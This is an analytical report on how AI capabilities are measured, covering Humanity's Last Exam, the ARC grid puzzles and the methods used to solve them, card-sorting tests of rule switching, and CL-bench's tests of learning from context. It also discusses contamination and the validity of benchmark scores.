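Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. They compare losses as ratios, and in the table the ratio of GPT-5's loss with scattered pieces to its loss in openings rises from 15 with minimal reasoning to 31 with moderate reasoning. But the ratio rose because GPT-5's play in openings became almost perfect. Reasoning also cut its illegal moves with scattered pieces from 65% to 12%, and memory is unlikely to explain that improvement, since the positions were random. The study is good evidence that familiarity mattered a great deal to models answering quickly, but weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because the only model it tested with more reasoning, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

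### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, some of them kept secret by its makers, intended to stay ahead of what models can answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries wrote the questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes, as the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). One question asks how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 41% of the questions are mathematical.

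The organisers first tested each proposed question on leading models and accepted it only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this stage, and expert reviewers cut them to 2,500 public questions and a separate private set. Early scores were therefore low partly because of how the questions were selected. The table shows how scores on the exam, in per cent, have risen since.

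| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.7 | |
| o1 (2024) | 8.0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21.6 | |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.3 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | | 74.2 |

The 8% for o1 was the best score on the full exam among the models tested for the exam's release. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, already thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It is hard to compare with o1's because it was obtained with tools such as web search and code execution, but the tools do not account for most of the rise, since Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them.

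Secrecy could not have prevented this, because most of the exam was never secret. Anyone can download the 2,500 public questions with their answers, and developers of models released after January 2025 could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Scale Labs describes the private set as a way to check periodically whether models have overfitted to the public questions, so it can detect the problem only after it has occurred.

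A model with web access can also find answers online during the exam. According to a web page on Mythos Preview's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and a second model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on such a site. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. These precautions do not address answers a model learned in training.

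Scores would soon have risen even if the exam had been completely secret. Keeping the question about hummingbird anatomy private does not remove the anatomical literature from a model's training data, and a model that gets better at mathematics will solve more hard problems whether or not it has seen them.

The rise therefore probably came from some mixture of leaked answers, wider knowledge and better reasoning. If scores on the private questions had risen as much as those on the public ones, leaked answers could not have been the main cause. That comparison still would not show how much of the rise came from knowledge and how much from reasoning, because the exam tests both. Nobody can work out the number of tendons by reasoning alone, while a new mathematical problem may need several steps that no textbook sets out together.

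Some of the exam's official answers are also wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated the share at around 30% for text-only chemistry and biology questions, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this. In September 2026 they released a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%.

Before any model came close to a high score, the exam's makers had explained what one would mean. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently or had general intelligence. Every question on the exam has an answer that the person who wrote it already knew, unlike the unpublished research problems that some examiners have since used.

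## Late 2024 to 2026: reasoning models solve the ARC grid puzzles

The best contest score on the hidden ARC puzzles rose from 20% in 2020 to only 33% at the end of 2023. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a yearly contest that offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Nobody won that money in 2024, but by the end of the year the contest record had passed 50%, and an unreleased OpenAI model had scored 87.5% under looser rules.

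In the contest, each team's program had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, to solve 100 fully private puzzles. It had two attempts at each test grid. Commercial models can't enter, because using one means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers set up a separate leaderboard for these models, which used 100 semi-private puzzles and allowed about 1,000 times as much computing power.

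### Training on the puzzle itself

The most successful contest entries used test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights on the examples of the very puzzle it is about to solve. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe one version in detail. They started with a Llama model that they had already trained on artificial puzzles in ARC's style. Given a new puzzle with three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, their program takes these steps:

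1. It makes practice puzzles by hiding one answer at a time. The model sees A and B complete and has to produce the output of C, then sees A and C and has to produce the output of B, and so on.
2. It makes more practice puzzles by reordering the demonstrations, flipping and rotating the grids, and swapping colours, up to a limit of 250.
3. It trains a small set of extra weights on these practice puzzles and leaves the main model unchanged. Each puzzle gets its own extra weights.
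4. The model answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real test. The program turns the answers back the right way round and submits the two most common ones.

On a sample of 80 public puzzles, this raised the score of a model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29%. Leaving out the flips, rotations and colour swaps cut the score by more than half. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of all 400 public evaluation puzzles.

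The model had the same demonstrations in its prompt before and after the extra training, so it learned little from them through in-context learning alone and much more once its weights were changed. But the developers also built some knowledge of ARC into the program, namely that flipping, turning or recolouring a whole puzzle leaves an equally good puzzle. For example, a puzzle in which shapes fall to the bottom of the grid can be rotated so that they move to one side, and the model can practise on both versions.

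Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. A team called MindsAI, which had pioneered test-time training on ARC, scored 55.5% but kept its code private, so it could not claim a prize. The winners also used test-time training, and they added a better way of choosing between possible answers. They explain in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) that a language model fills in a grid's cells one at a time and cannot go back to change one. After an early mistake, it may build the whole grid around that mistake with great confidence. In a rotated version of the puzzle, the model reaches the same cell at a different point, and the mistake may then look implausible.

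Their program first collects every output grid to which the model gives more than a certain probability in at least one version of the puzzle. It then scores each candidate *s* for puzzle *p* by

score(*s*) = Π<sub>*j*</sub> *P*( *φ*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*) | *φ*<sub>*j*</sub>(*p*) ),

where each *φ*<sub>*j*</sub> is one way of flipping, turning or recolouring the puzzle and its answer together. Suppose the model gives one grid a probability of 0.6 in the original puzzle but 0.01 in the rotated one, and gives another grid 0.3 in both. The first grid looks better in the original, but its score is 0.006 and the other's is 0.09, so the program chooses the second.

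A later version solved 71.6% of the public evaluation puzzles for about two cents each. But scores on public puzzles tend to overstate a system's ability. For example, a combined system from Akyürek and colleagues solved 62.8% of the public puzzles but 47.5% of the semi-private ones.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the contest, test a preview of its reasoning model o3. The table shows scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in per cent.

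| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| o1-preview | 18 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5 |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 41 |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 53 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, after revising its price estimates in 2025. A person would do the same work for about $5. The post calls the result a genuine breakthrough because four years of ever larger models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, had raised the score only from 0% to 5%. OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 works, but the post speculates that it searches through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solves the puzzle, whereas earlier models could only retrieve a method they already had.

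OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the 400 public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant to teach solvers the format and the core knowledge priors. The test used different, hidden puzzles, so o3 was not repeating answers. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped, because ARC Prize had no version of the model trained without the puzzles.

The released o3 differed from the preview in too many ways to supply that comparison. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, and in April 2025 the model scored 41% or 53%, depending on the effort setting. But ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also used a different underlying model, tuned it for chat and allowed it less computing than the preview. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. The release still shows that a reasoning model could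 solve about half of the hidden puzzles without direct training on ARC, roughly ten times GPT-4o's share. Some indirect exposure is likely, because the puzzles have been online since 2019.

### ARC-AGI-2

The organisers were already replacing ARC-AGI-1. The test was open to brute force, and it had only 100 private puzzles, which four contests had reused. Entrants had received about 10,000 scores on these puzzles, and each score could reveal a little about them, because a team that changes its program and sees its score rise learns that the change helps on the hidden puzzles.

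ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but makes the rules harder. A solver may have to combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or work out what a symbol means. For example, a small key in one corner might show that shapes with one hole should turn red and shapes with two holes should turn blue. The solver must first recognise that it is a key. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

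More than 400 people with no training in such puzzles tested the new set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it. Some people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person would not necessarily solve them all, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify.

The released version of o3 scored below 3%. The next table lists the scores that followed. The contest entries ran offline on the private puzzles, while the other systems used commercial models.

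| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from Poetiq | 54 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25 |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation published the last of these results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's system, entered under the team name Fields Model, beat the previous winning score of 24.03% by 67 percentage points. Three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize had already announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that the 2026 contest would be the last official one to use this test.

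Chen's score is lower than GPT-6.2's, but it is better protected against leaks. Testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private puzzles to it over the internet, and its developer could in principle keep them. The contest programs ran offline on puzzles that had never left the organisers' control, so leaked answers are very unlikely to explain Chen's 91.25%.

Scores on the grid puzzles now reveal little about the differences between leading models. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten model releases since June 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

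### Refinement loops and program-writing agents

Much of the progress in 2025 came from refinement loops, which improve a candidate solution step by step in response to feedback. Some loops refine a program or a written instruction. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training, which refines the model's weights.

For example, in the puzzle with the red shapes and the green bar, a model might first write a program that deletes the red shape. The program reproduces the first demonstration but fails on the second, where the red shape stays. The software reports the failure, and the model writes a new program that deletes the smaller shape instead. This one reproduces both demonstrations, so the software runs it on the test grid and submits the result.

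In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used a simpler version of this idea to reach 43% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and revised the most promising ones. *ARC Prize 2024* estimated that the same approach would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing was used.

Later systems improved the search. Jeremy Berman's system wrote candidate rules in English, while Eric Pang's wrote Python and built up a library of useful functions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman's system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and Pang's scored 26.0%. The company Poetiq ran Gemini 3 Pro in a loop, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's contest, reports that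 the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer, proposing a rule, checking it against the demonstrations and revising it. They often reason for longer than a puzzle requires. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its slower version, Deep Think, used 138,000.

By 2026 teams could run program-writing agents on contest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model, work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A separate refiner then inspects their solutions and corrects the proposed grids. The model has 176 billion weights, so Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest at lower precision to fit it on four modest graphics processors.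 The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which shows intermediate results on a different set of puzzles from the final private one. Frieder credits the result to many small design and training choices rather than one decisive idea.

A loop checks its programs against the demonstrations that come with each new puzzle, so it needs no collection of solved ARC puzzles for checking. It still depends on a model to propose good programs, and those models had been trained on enormous amounts of text and code. ARC Prize found that loops helped only when the model already had enough knowledge of the kind of task.

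### Networks that start from nothing

Other researchers tested how much a system could do without prior training. Isaac Liao's CompressARC is the most extreme case. Its 76,000 weights start at random values for each puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description that reproduces the grids it is given. A rule such as "delete the smaller shape" takes far fewer bits than a list of every cell in the demonstration outputs, and it also determines the missing output. CompressARC uses ordinary neural network training to find an approximate version of the shortest description. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

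A fifth of the puzzles is a low score by 2026 standards, but it equals the winning result of 2020, and CompressARC achieved it without the winner's library of 142 handmade functions. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has almost no experience but some priors, or built-in knowledge, because Liao designed the network to treat the colours and directions of a grid symmetrically.

Networks trained on other ARC puzzles score higher. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, revises its draft of the output grid up to 16 times. It scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports nearly the same scores from a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles, including the demonstrations from the test puzzles. Vakde also says that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set appears in the training set. If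 so, those puzzles require only new combinations of familiar ideas.

Some systems use no neural networks. One is AlexNot, which Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs with the help of handwritten detectors for core knowledge, and it solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each.

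The next table orders these systems roughly by how much they had learned before attempting a puzzle. The scores come from different sets of ARC puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | Learned beforehand | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Nothing | 20 | 4 |
| AlexNot | Nothing, but with handwritten concepts | | 13 |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | 44 | 7 |
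| NVARC | General text, then many artificial puzzles | | 24 |
| Berman's loop with Grok 4 | Whatever Grok 4 had learned | 80 | 29 |
| Frieder's agents | Whatever Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had learned | | 87 |
| GPT-6.2 | Undisclosed | 98.5 | 95.8 |

A system can solve a substantial minority of ARC-AGI-1 with no prior data, so those puzzles do not require a memory of the internet. On ARC-AGI-2, the high scores all belong to systems built on large models with extensive earlier training. These models also use far more computing, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the data. Faisal mentions one exception to the low scores of small networks, a model with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard after training from scratch. "From scratch" means only that the weights started out random, so the network could still have trained on any number of puzzles.

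### Practising on lookalikes

A secret set of puzzles protects against memorised answers, but it offers less protection if a developer can produce puzzles much like the secret ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles in ARC's style, then check the solutions automatically, which is easy with grids. The developer would train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeat the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, nearly every puzzle in the secret set would resemble one the model had practised, so solving it would take little new reasoning.

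This is the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues worried about, on a much larger scale. A secret test set cannot expose the problem if its puzzles come from the same pool as the public ones.

Contest teams openly train on artificial puzzles that resemble ARC's. NVARC relied heavily on them, and one published collection contains 400,000, a thousand times as many as the original training set. Franzen and colleagues avoided such collections because some of the puzzles might imitate the evaluation set. They used only a program that generates new examples of the 400 public training puzzles.

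Commercial developers rarely disclose what they train on, so the evidence against them is indirect. ARC Prize believes that leading models have overfitted to ARC in this way, deliberately or not, and cites a transcript from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's website displays the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta. The testers' prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither colours nor ARC, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

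The model's correct matching of the digits 3 and 6 to ARC's colours is convincing evidence that its training data included material about ARC. Random matching to the ten colours would get both right one time in 90, and the model had no reason to mention colours. But this is weak evidence about how the model solves puzzles. The colour code has been in public software since 2019, and many articles about ARC show the digits and colours together, so a model could have learned the code without training on any puzzles. Knowing that 6 is magenta also doesn't help to find a puzzle's rule, since the colours are arbitrary labels. ARC Prize says it can't tell how much this kind of exposure raises scores.

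Another argument is that the result still counts even if developers trained on similar puzzles. The organisers published training puzzles so that solvers could prepare, and someone who has practised on grid puzzles still has to find the rule in a new one. The private puzzles are also supposed to follow different rules from the public ones and from each other, so even a well-prepared system must at least combine what it knows in a new way.

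This defence rebuts the charge of memorisation, but ARC scores alone still don't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula counts practice against a system. A model that practised on a million similar puzzles might get the same score as a person who has never seen an ARC puzzle.

o3's score fell from 53% on the old puzzles to 3% on the new ones, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Lookalikes of the old puzzles had been circulating for years and may have helped o3, but the new puzzles were also much harder. A better experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in their practice on ARC-style puzzles and test both on the private set. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that examiners who want to measure generalisation make their private tasks out of distribution, or systematically different from anything they have published.

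### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model could produce a correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's author intended, even if it had never practised on ARC. In the ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues, o3 sometimes produced correct grids without finding the intended rule. Refinement loops can make the same error because they accept any program that reproduces the demonstrations.

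ARC's scoring detects such a rule only if the rule gives a wrong answer on a test grid, and most puzzles have only one or two test grids. More grids would expose more of these rules. *ConceptARC at Scale* used ten per puzzle, and the best model it tested, a fairly small open one, usually solved at least one grid but not all ten.

Program-writing systems make this easier to investigate. Beger and colleagues had to ask o3 what rule it had used, and a model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate. A program is itself the rule the system used, so a researcher can read it or run it on any number of new grids. The winning entries of 2026 are all open source, so anyone can check how often they solved a puzzle as its author intended.

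## 2025 and 2026: switching rules and learning invented knowledge

The rule in an ARC puzzle never changes. Other researchers have used a card game that psychologists have given to people since the 1940s to test whether a model can give up a rule that has stopped working. In February 2026, Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench, which tests whether a model can learn from a long document in its prompt, such as the laws of an invented country.

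### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The player sees four cards, which show one red triangle (A), two green stars (B), three yellow crosses (C) and four blue circles (D). Each new card matches one of them by colour, another by shape and another by number. A hidden rule determines which match counts, and the player learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning after a set number of right answers in a row, which is three in this invented run.

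| Round | New card | Hidden rule | Player's choice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two blue crosses | Colour | C, by shape | Wrong |
| 2 | Four red stars | Colour | A, by colour | Right |
| 3 | One green circle | Colour | B, by colour | Right |
| 4 | Three blue stars | Colour | D, by colour | Right |
| 5 | Two red circles | Number | A, by colour | Wrong |
| 6 | Four yellow triangles | Number | C, by colour | Wrong |
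| 7 | One blue cross | Number | A, by number | Right |

The mistake in round 5 is unavoidable, because the player has no sign that the rule has changed. In round 6 the player chooses by colour again, despite having seen it fail. Psychologists call this a perseverative error. They use the test to measure cognitive flexibility, the ability to drop a rule that has stopped working and adopt a new one. People with schizophrenia, for example, tend to do worse on it. The best strategy is to keep a rule while it works and try another as soon as it fails.

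### Five models against 120 people

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave 64 rounds of this test to 120 people and to five models released in 2024 and early 2025. The rule changed after eight right answers in a row. People and models received the same instructions, which listed the three possible rules and said that the rule would change from time to time.

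The middle column of the table shows how far each model's number of correct answers was above people's. The last column compares perseverative errors with all other errors, and a positive number means perseverative errors were more common. Both columns are in standard deviations.

| | Advantage over people | Perseverative minus other errors |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.48 |
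| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.33 | −1.01 |
| People | | −0.87 |

Four of the models did significantly better than people and came close to the best strategy's score. DeepSeek-R1 did not differ significantly from people.

People made mostly non-perseverative errors, while most of the models made more perseverative errors than non-perseverative ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reach their decisions by a different process, but it may show only that the models made few careless mistakes. They define a perseverative error as one that comes from applying an earlier rule after a change. Read literally, that includes the first error after each change, which even a perfect player can't avoid. A perfect player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time, which adds half a non-perseverative error on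 average. Such a player would therefore make about twice as many perseverative errors as non-perseverative ones.

### An easy and a hard version

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) present NeuroCognition, a set of three psychological tests adapted for models, including card sorting. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the cards either described in words or shown as pictures. The easy version has six rounds, with each of three rules used twice, and allows 64 guesses in total. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth rule and has eight rounds, with 96 guesses. In some runs of the hard version, a card can match an option in several ways at once, so a correct guess doesn't reveal which rule is in force.

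The player completes a rule by giving five right answers in a row. The score is

score = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 5/*g*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *N* is the number of rules to complete and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of guesses the player needed for rule *i*. An unfinished rule adds nothing. Someone who makes two mistakes and then gives five right answers scores 5/7, or 0.71, for that rule.

A perfect score is nearly impossible on this scale, because a player who cannot foresee a rule change makes at least one mistake after it and scores at most 5/6, or 0.83. If every card matches each option in only one way, the best strategy averages about 0.79 on the easy version. Eleven people averaged 0.78 over all versions, from 0.74 on the hard version with pictures to 0.82 on the easy version in words. This is close to the highest achievable score, so a model that matches them has little room to do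 better.

The best models matched or beat people when the cards were described in words, and more models reached the human range on card sorting than on either of the other two tests. Scores were lower when the cards were shown as pictures, and on the hard version of the test. When weaker models worked from pictures, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one that had already failed.

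### Would familiarity or a written record explain the scores?

The card test is decades old, and models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of it. To reduce the effect of memory, Li and colleagues reworded the task as a game about treasure chests. They also tested GPT-4o with 15 variants of the prompt, and the proportions of its different types of error stayed much the same.

A model may recognise the test even when it is reworded, because the player still matches symbols by colour, shape or number. But knowing the test doesn't reveal which rule is in force, so the model can recall only the strategy. The instructions already contained most of that strategy, since they told players to adjust their rule after an error. In the terms used for in-context learning, a high score may reflect task recognition more than task learning.

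A second objection is that the models had a written record. Every prompt listed the item, the model's choice, its stated reason and the result for each earlier round. People saw the result of each round as they played but had to remember earlier rounds.

Haznitrama and colleagues also put the full history in the prompt. They reply that the history never contains the rule, so a model still has to infer it and notice when it changes. When they gave people the history too, the average human score rose from 0.78 to 0.84, though this result comes from only 11 people. Such a modest gain is to be expected, because a player needs to remember little more than which rules have failed since the last change.

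Another NeuroCognition test depends more on memory. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they were given the history. GPT-5 always had the history, but scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as pictures and 0.99 when it also received the information as text. Having the history may therefore give models an unfair advantage in remembering, but it does not guarantee that they can use it.

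### When an agent's tools stop working

Ye (2026) disguised rule switching more thoroughly in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. Each model worked as a scheduling agent inside a harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and passes on its actions. The agent had three groups of tools that could all do the same job, but only one group worked reliably at a time. In a session of 90 turns, the reliable group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tools' descriptions stayed the same, so the agent could discover a change only from failed calls.

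Unlike a card player, the agent can try several options in one turn. Ye therefore measured the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each change and multiplied these shares to get an accuracy score. An agent that sends half its calls to the reliable group after one change and a quarter after the next scores 0.125.

The first two columns below show what happened after a switch to a group that had never been reliable before. The last two show average accuracy with the normal prompt and with an added instruction to reuse the tool that last worked and switch groups after a failure.

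| Model | Calls to the reliable group, % | Turns completed, % | Accuracy | Accuracy with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 66 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had low accuracy but completed most turns, because it kept calling the reliable group alongside others. It also spread its calls in control runs where the second change did not happen. This is a sensible precaution if extra calls do little harm, so its low accuracy doesn't show that it missed the change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left out the reliable group in 57% of turns, which is a clearer failure.

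The added instruction is the best strategy for card sorting, and the players in the study by Li and colleagues had received something close to it. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could evidently follow it but did not adopt it unprompted. The other two models hardly improved even when told the strategy. A high score at card sorting may therefore overstate how readily a model will switch without a warning that the rules can change.

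The wording of tool descriptions also affected how many groups agents used. In two other settings, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups when the groups were described as rivals.

### CL-bench and invented knowledge

Card sorting requires a model to choose among a few rules it already knows. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test what they call "context learning", which means taking in new knowledge from a prompt and reasoning with it. It is closer to the Kalamang test, in which models translated a language using a grammar book in the prompt. CL-bench has 500 contexts, or bodies of source material, with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. About half the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.1 solved in each of the four categories.

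| Category | Example of material | Tasks | Average input, tokens | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | An invented country's legal system | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3 |
| Rule systems | The rules of a new game | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7 |
| Procedures | A product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8 |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental measurements | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1 |

Specialists wrote the material and spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To make the material novel, they invented some contexts entirely, such as a programming language with its own syntax. In others they altered real material, for instance by changing a historical event or a scientific definition, so that a model relying on what it had learned in training would go wrong. For the rest they used real documents that were obscure or very recent.

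Dou and colleagues removed this material from 1,000 tasks to check that the tasks depend on it. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them. This is strong evidence that a model needs the context, but weaker evidence that the knowledge in it is new. In one task, the model must calculate the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field from its measured positions. The model needs the measurements to answer, but the physics is in textbooks. Another task is to identify the corporation mentioned repeatedly in a real Ontario regulation on lifts and escalators. GPT-5.1 named the right corporation and attributed the answer to its own knowledge of the law.

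### One task and its grading

In one task, the context is the manual for an invented fleet of delivery drones. A user wants drone D-998 to take hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusty wind and insists on using the command "force_launch_override()" to skip the safety checks. The model's instructions are to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only commands from the manual.

To answer well, the model has to look for the override command and find that the manual doesn't contain one. It then has to build a proper sequence of commands for the delivery. The safety section requires a request for airspace permission, so the sequence must include "Safety_request_airspace()", although the user never mentioned it. Finally, the model has to put the drone's number and the destination into the commands.

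Gemini 3 Pro refused the override, but it left out the airspace request and did not fill in D-998 or Sector 4. It met two of the four criteria and scored zero, because Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. According to the benchmark's repository, GPT-5.1 grades only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

This makes the test strict, since a task has 16.6 criteria on average and one has 114. If a model met each criterion independently with probability *p*, it would solve about *p*<sup>16.6</sup> of such tasks, which is 17% when *p* is 0.90, 43% at 0.95 and 85% at 0.99. The calculation is rough because real errors cluster and tasks vary in their number of criteria, but it shows that a model can fail most tasks while getting most of each answer right.

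For example, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated an angle of 27.0 degrees in the electron problem but failed the task because it did not state the units of the measurements or justify its assumption about the direction of the field.

### Scores and errors

Ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of GPT-5.1's grades and found more than 90% of them accurate. An error rate just under 10% could move a score by several points, more than the gap between many of the models.

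They also sorted the failures by type, and many answers had more than one fault:

- Ignoring the context: the answer leaves out something the material contains, such as the airspace request. This happened in 55% of GPT-5.1's failures and in up to 66% for weaker models.
- Misusing the context: the model uses the material but misunderstands or misapplies it. The rate was at least 60% for every model, including the best ones.
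- Wrong format: the answer breaks an explicit instruction about its form. The rate was 35% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Refusal: the model declines to answer, usually because it considers the information insufficient. This was rare, at 3.3% or less.

Format errors matter for construct validity. A model that has understood an invented law but presents its ruling in the wrong layout has failed to follow an instruction, which is a different fault from failing to learn the law.

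CL-bench also has no human baseline. Dou and colleagues explain that the specialists who wrote the material could not be fair test subjects, and that other people might lack the background to understand it. They suggest giving newcomers to a field a fixed time to study. Until someone does this, we don't know whether 23.7% is poor by human standards, as people might also miss one criterion in 17.

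The newest standings are from May 2026, when the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.4 had taken the lead with 27.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 models, with 20.8%. These scores predate GPT-6.2, which almost solved ARC-AGI-2, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 learn from context.

Later scores will also be harder to trust. Tencent completed the test after releasing its HY 2.0 models, so those could not have trained on it, but anyone can now download all the tasks with their grading criteria. Tencent also competes on its own test. The model card for *Hy3 preview*, a later Tencent model, reports solid gains in context learning and says that the company based CL-bench on its own business.

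Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test of the same name, with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of activity. *CLBench-V*, a related test, adds images and has 3,443 items on subjects such as science, finance and spatial reasoning. On this test, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1. Some of its items come from existing public tests, so their novelty is less certain.

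### Why a rulebook is harder than three rules

GPT-5 and similar models can match people at card sorting, yet models of the same generation solve less than a quarter of CL-bench tasks. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a single mistake fails an entire CL-bench task but only slightly lowers a card-sorting score.

The tasks also differ in how much the model has to find for itself. A card player chooses among three or four simple rules, only one of which applies at a time. In the drone task, the model must notice that several rules apply together, including one that the user's request gives no reason to look for. A card player who picks the wrong rule also finds out at once and can try another, whereas a model that overlooks a clause in a manual usually gets no correction before it submits its answer.

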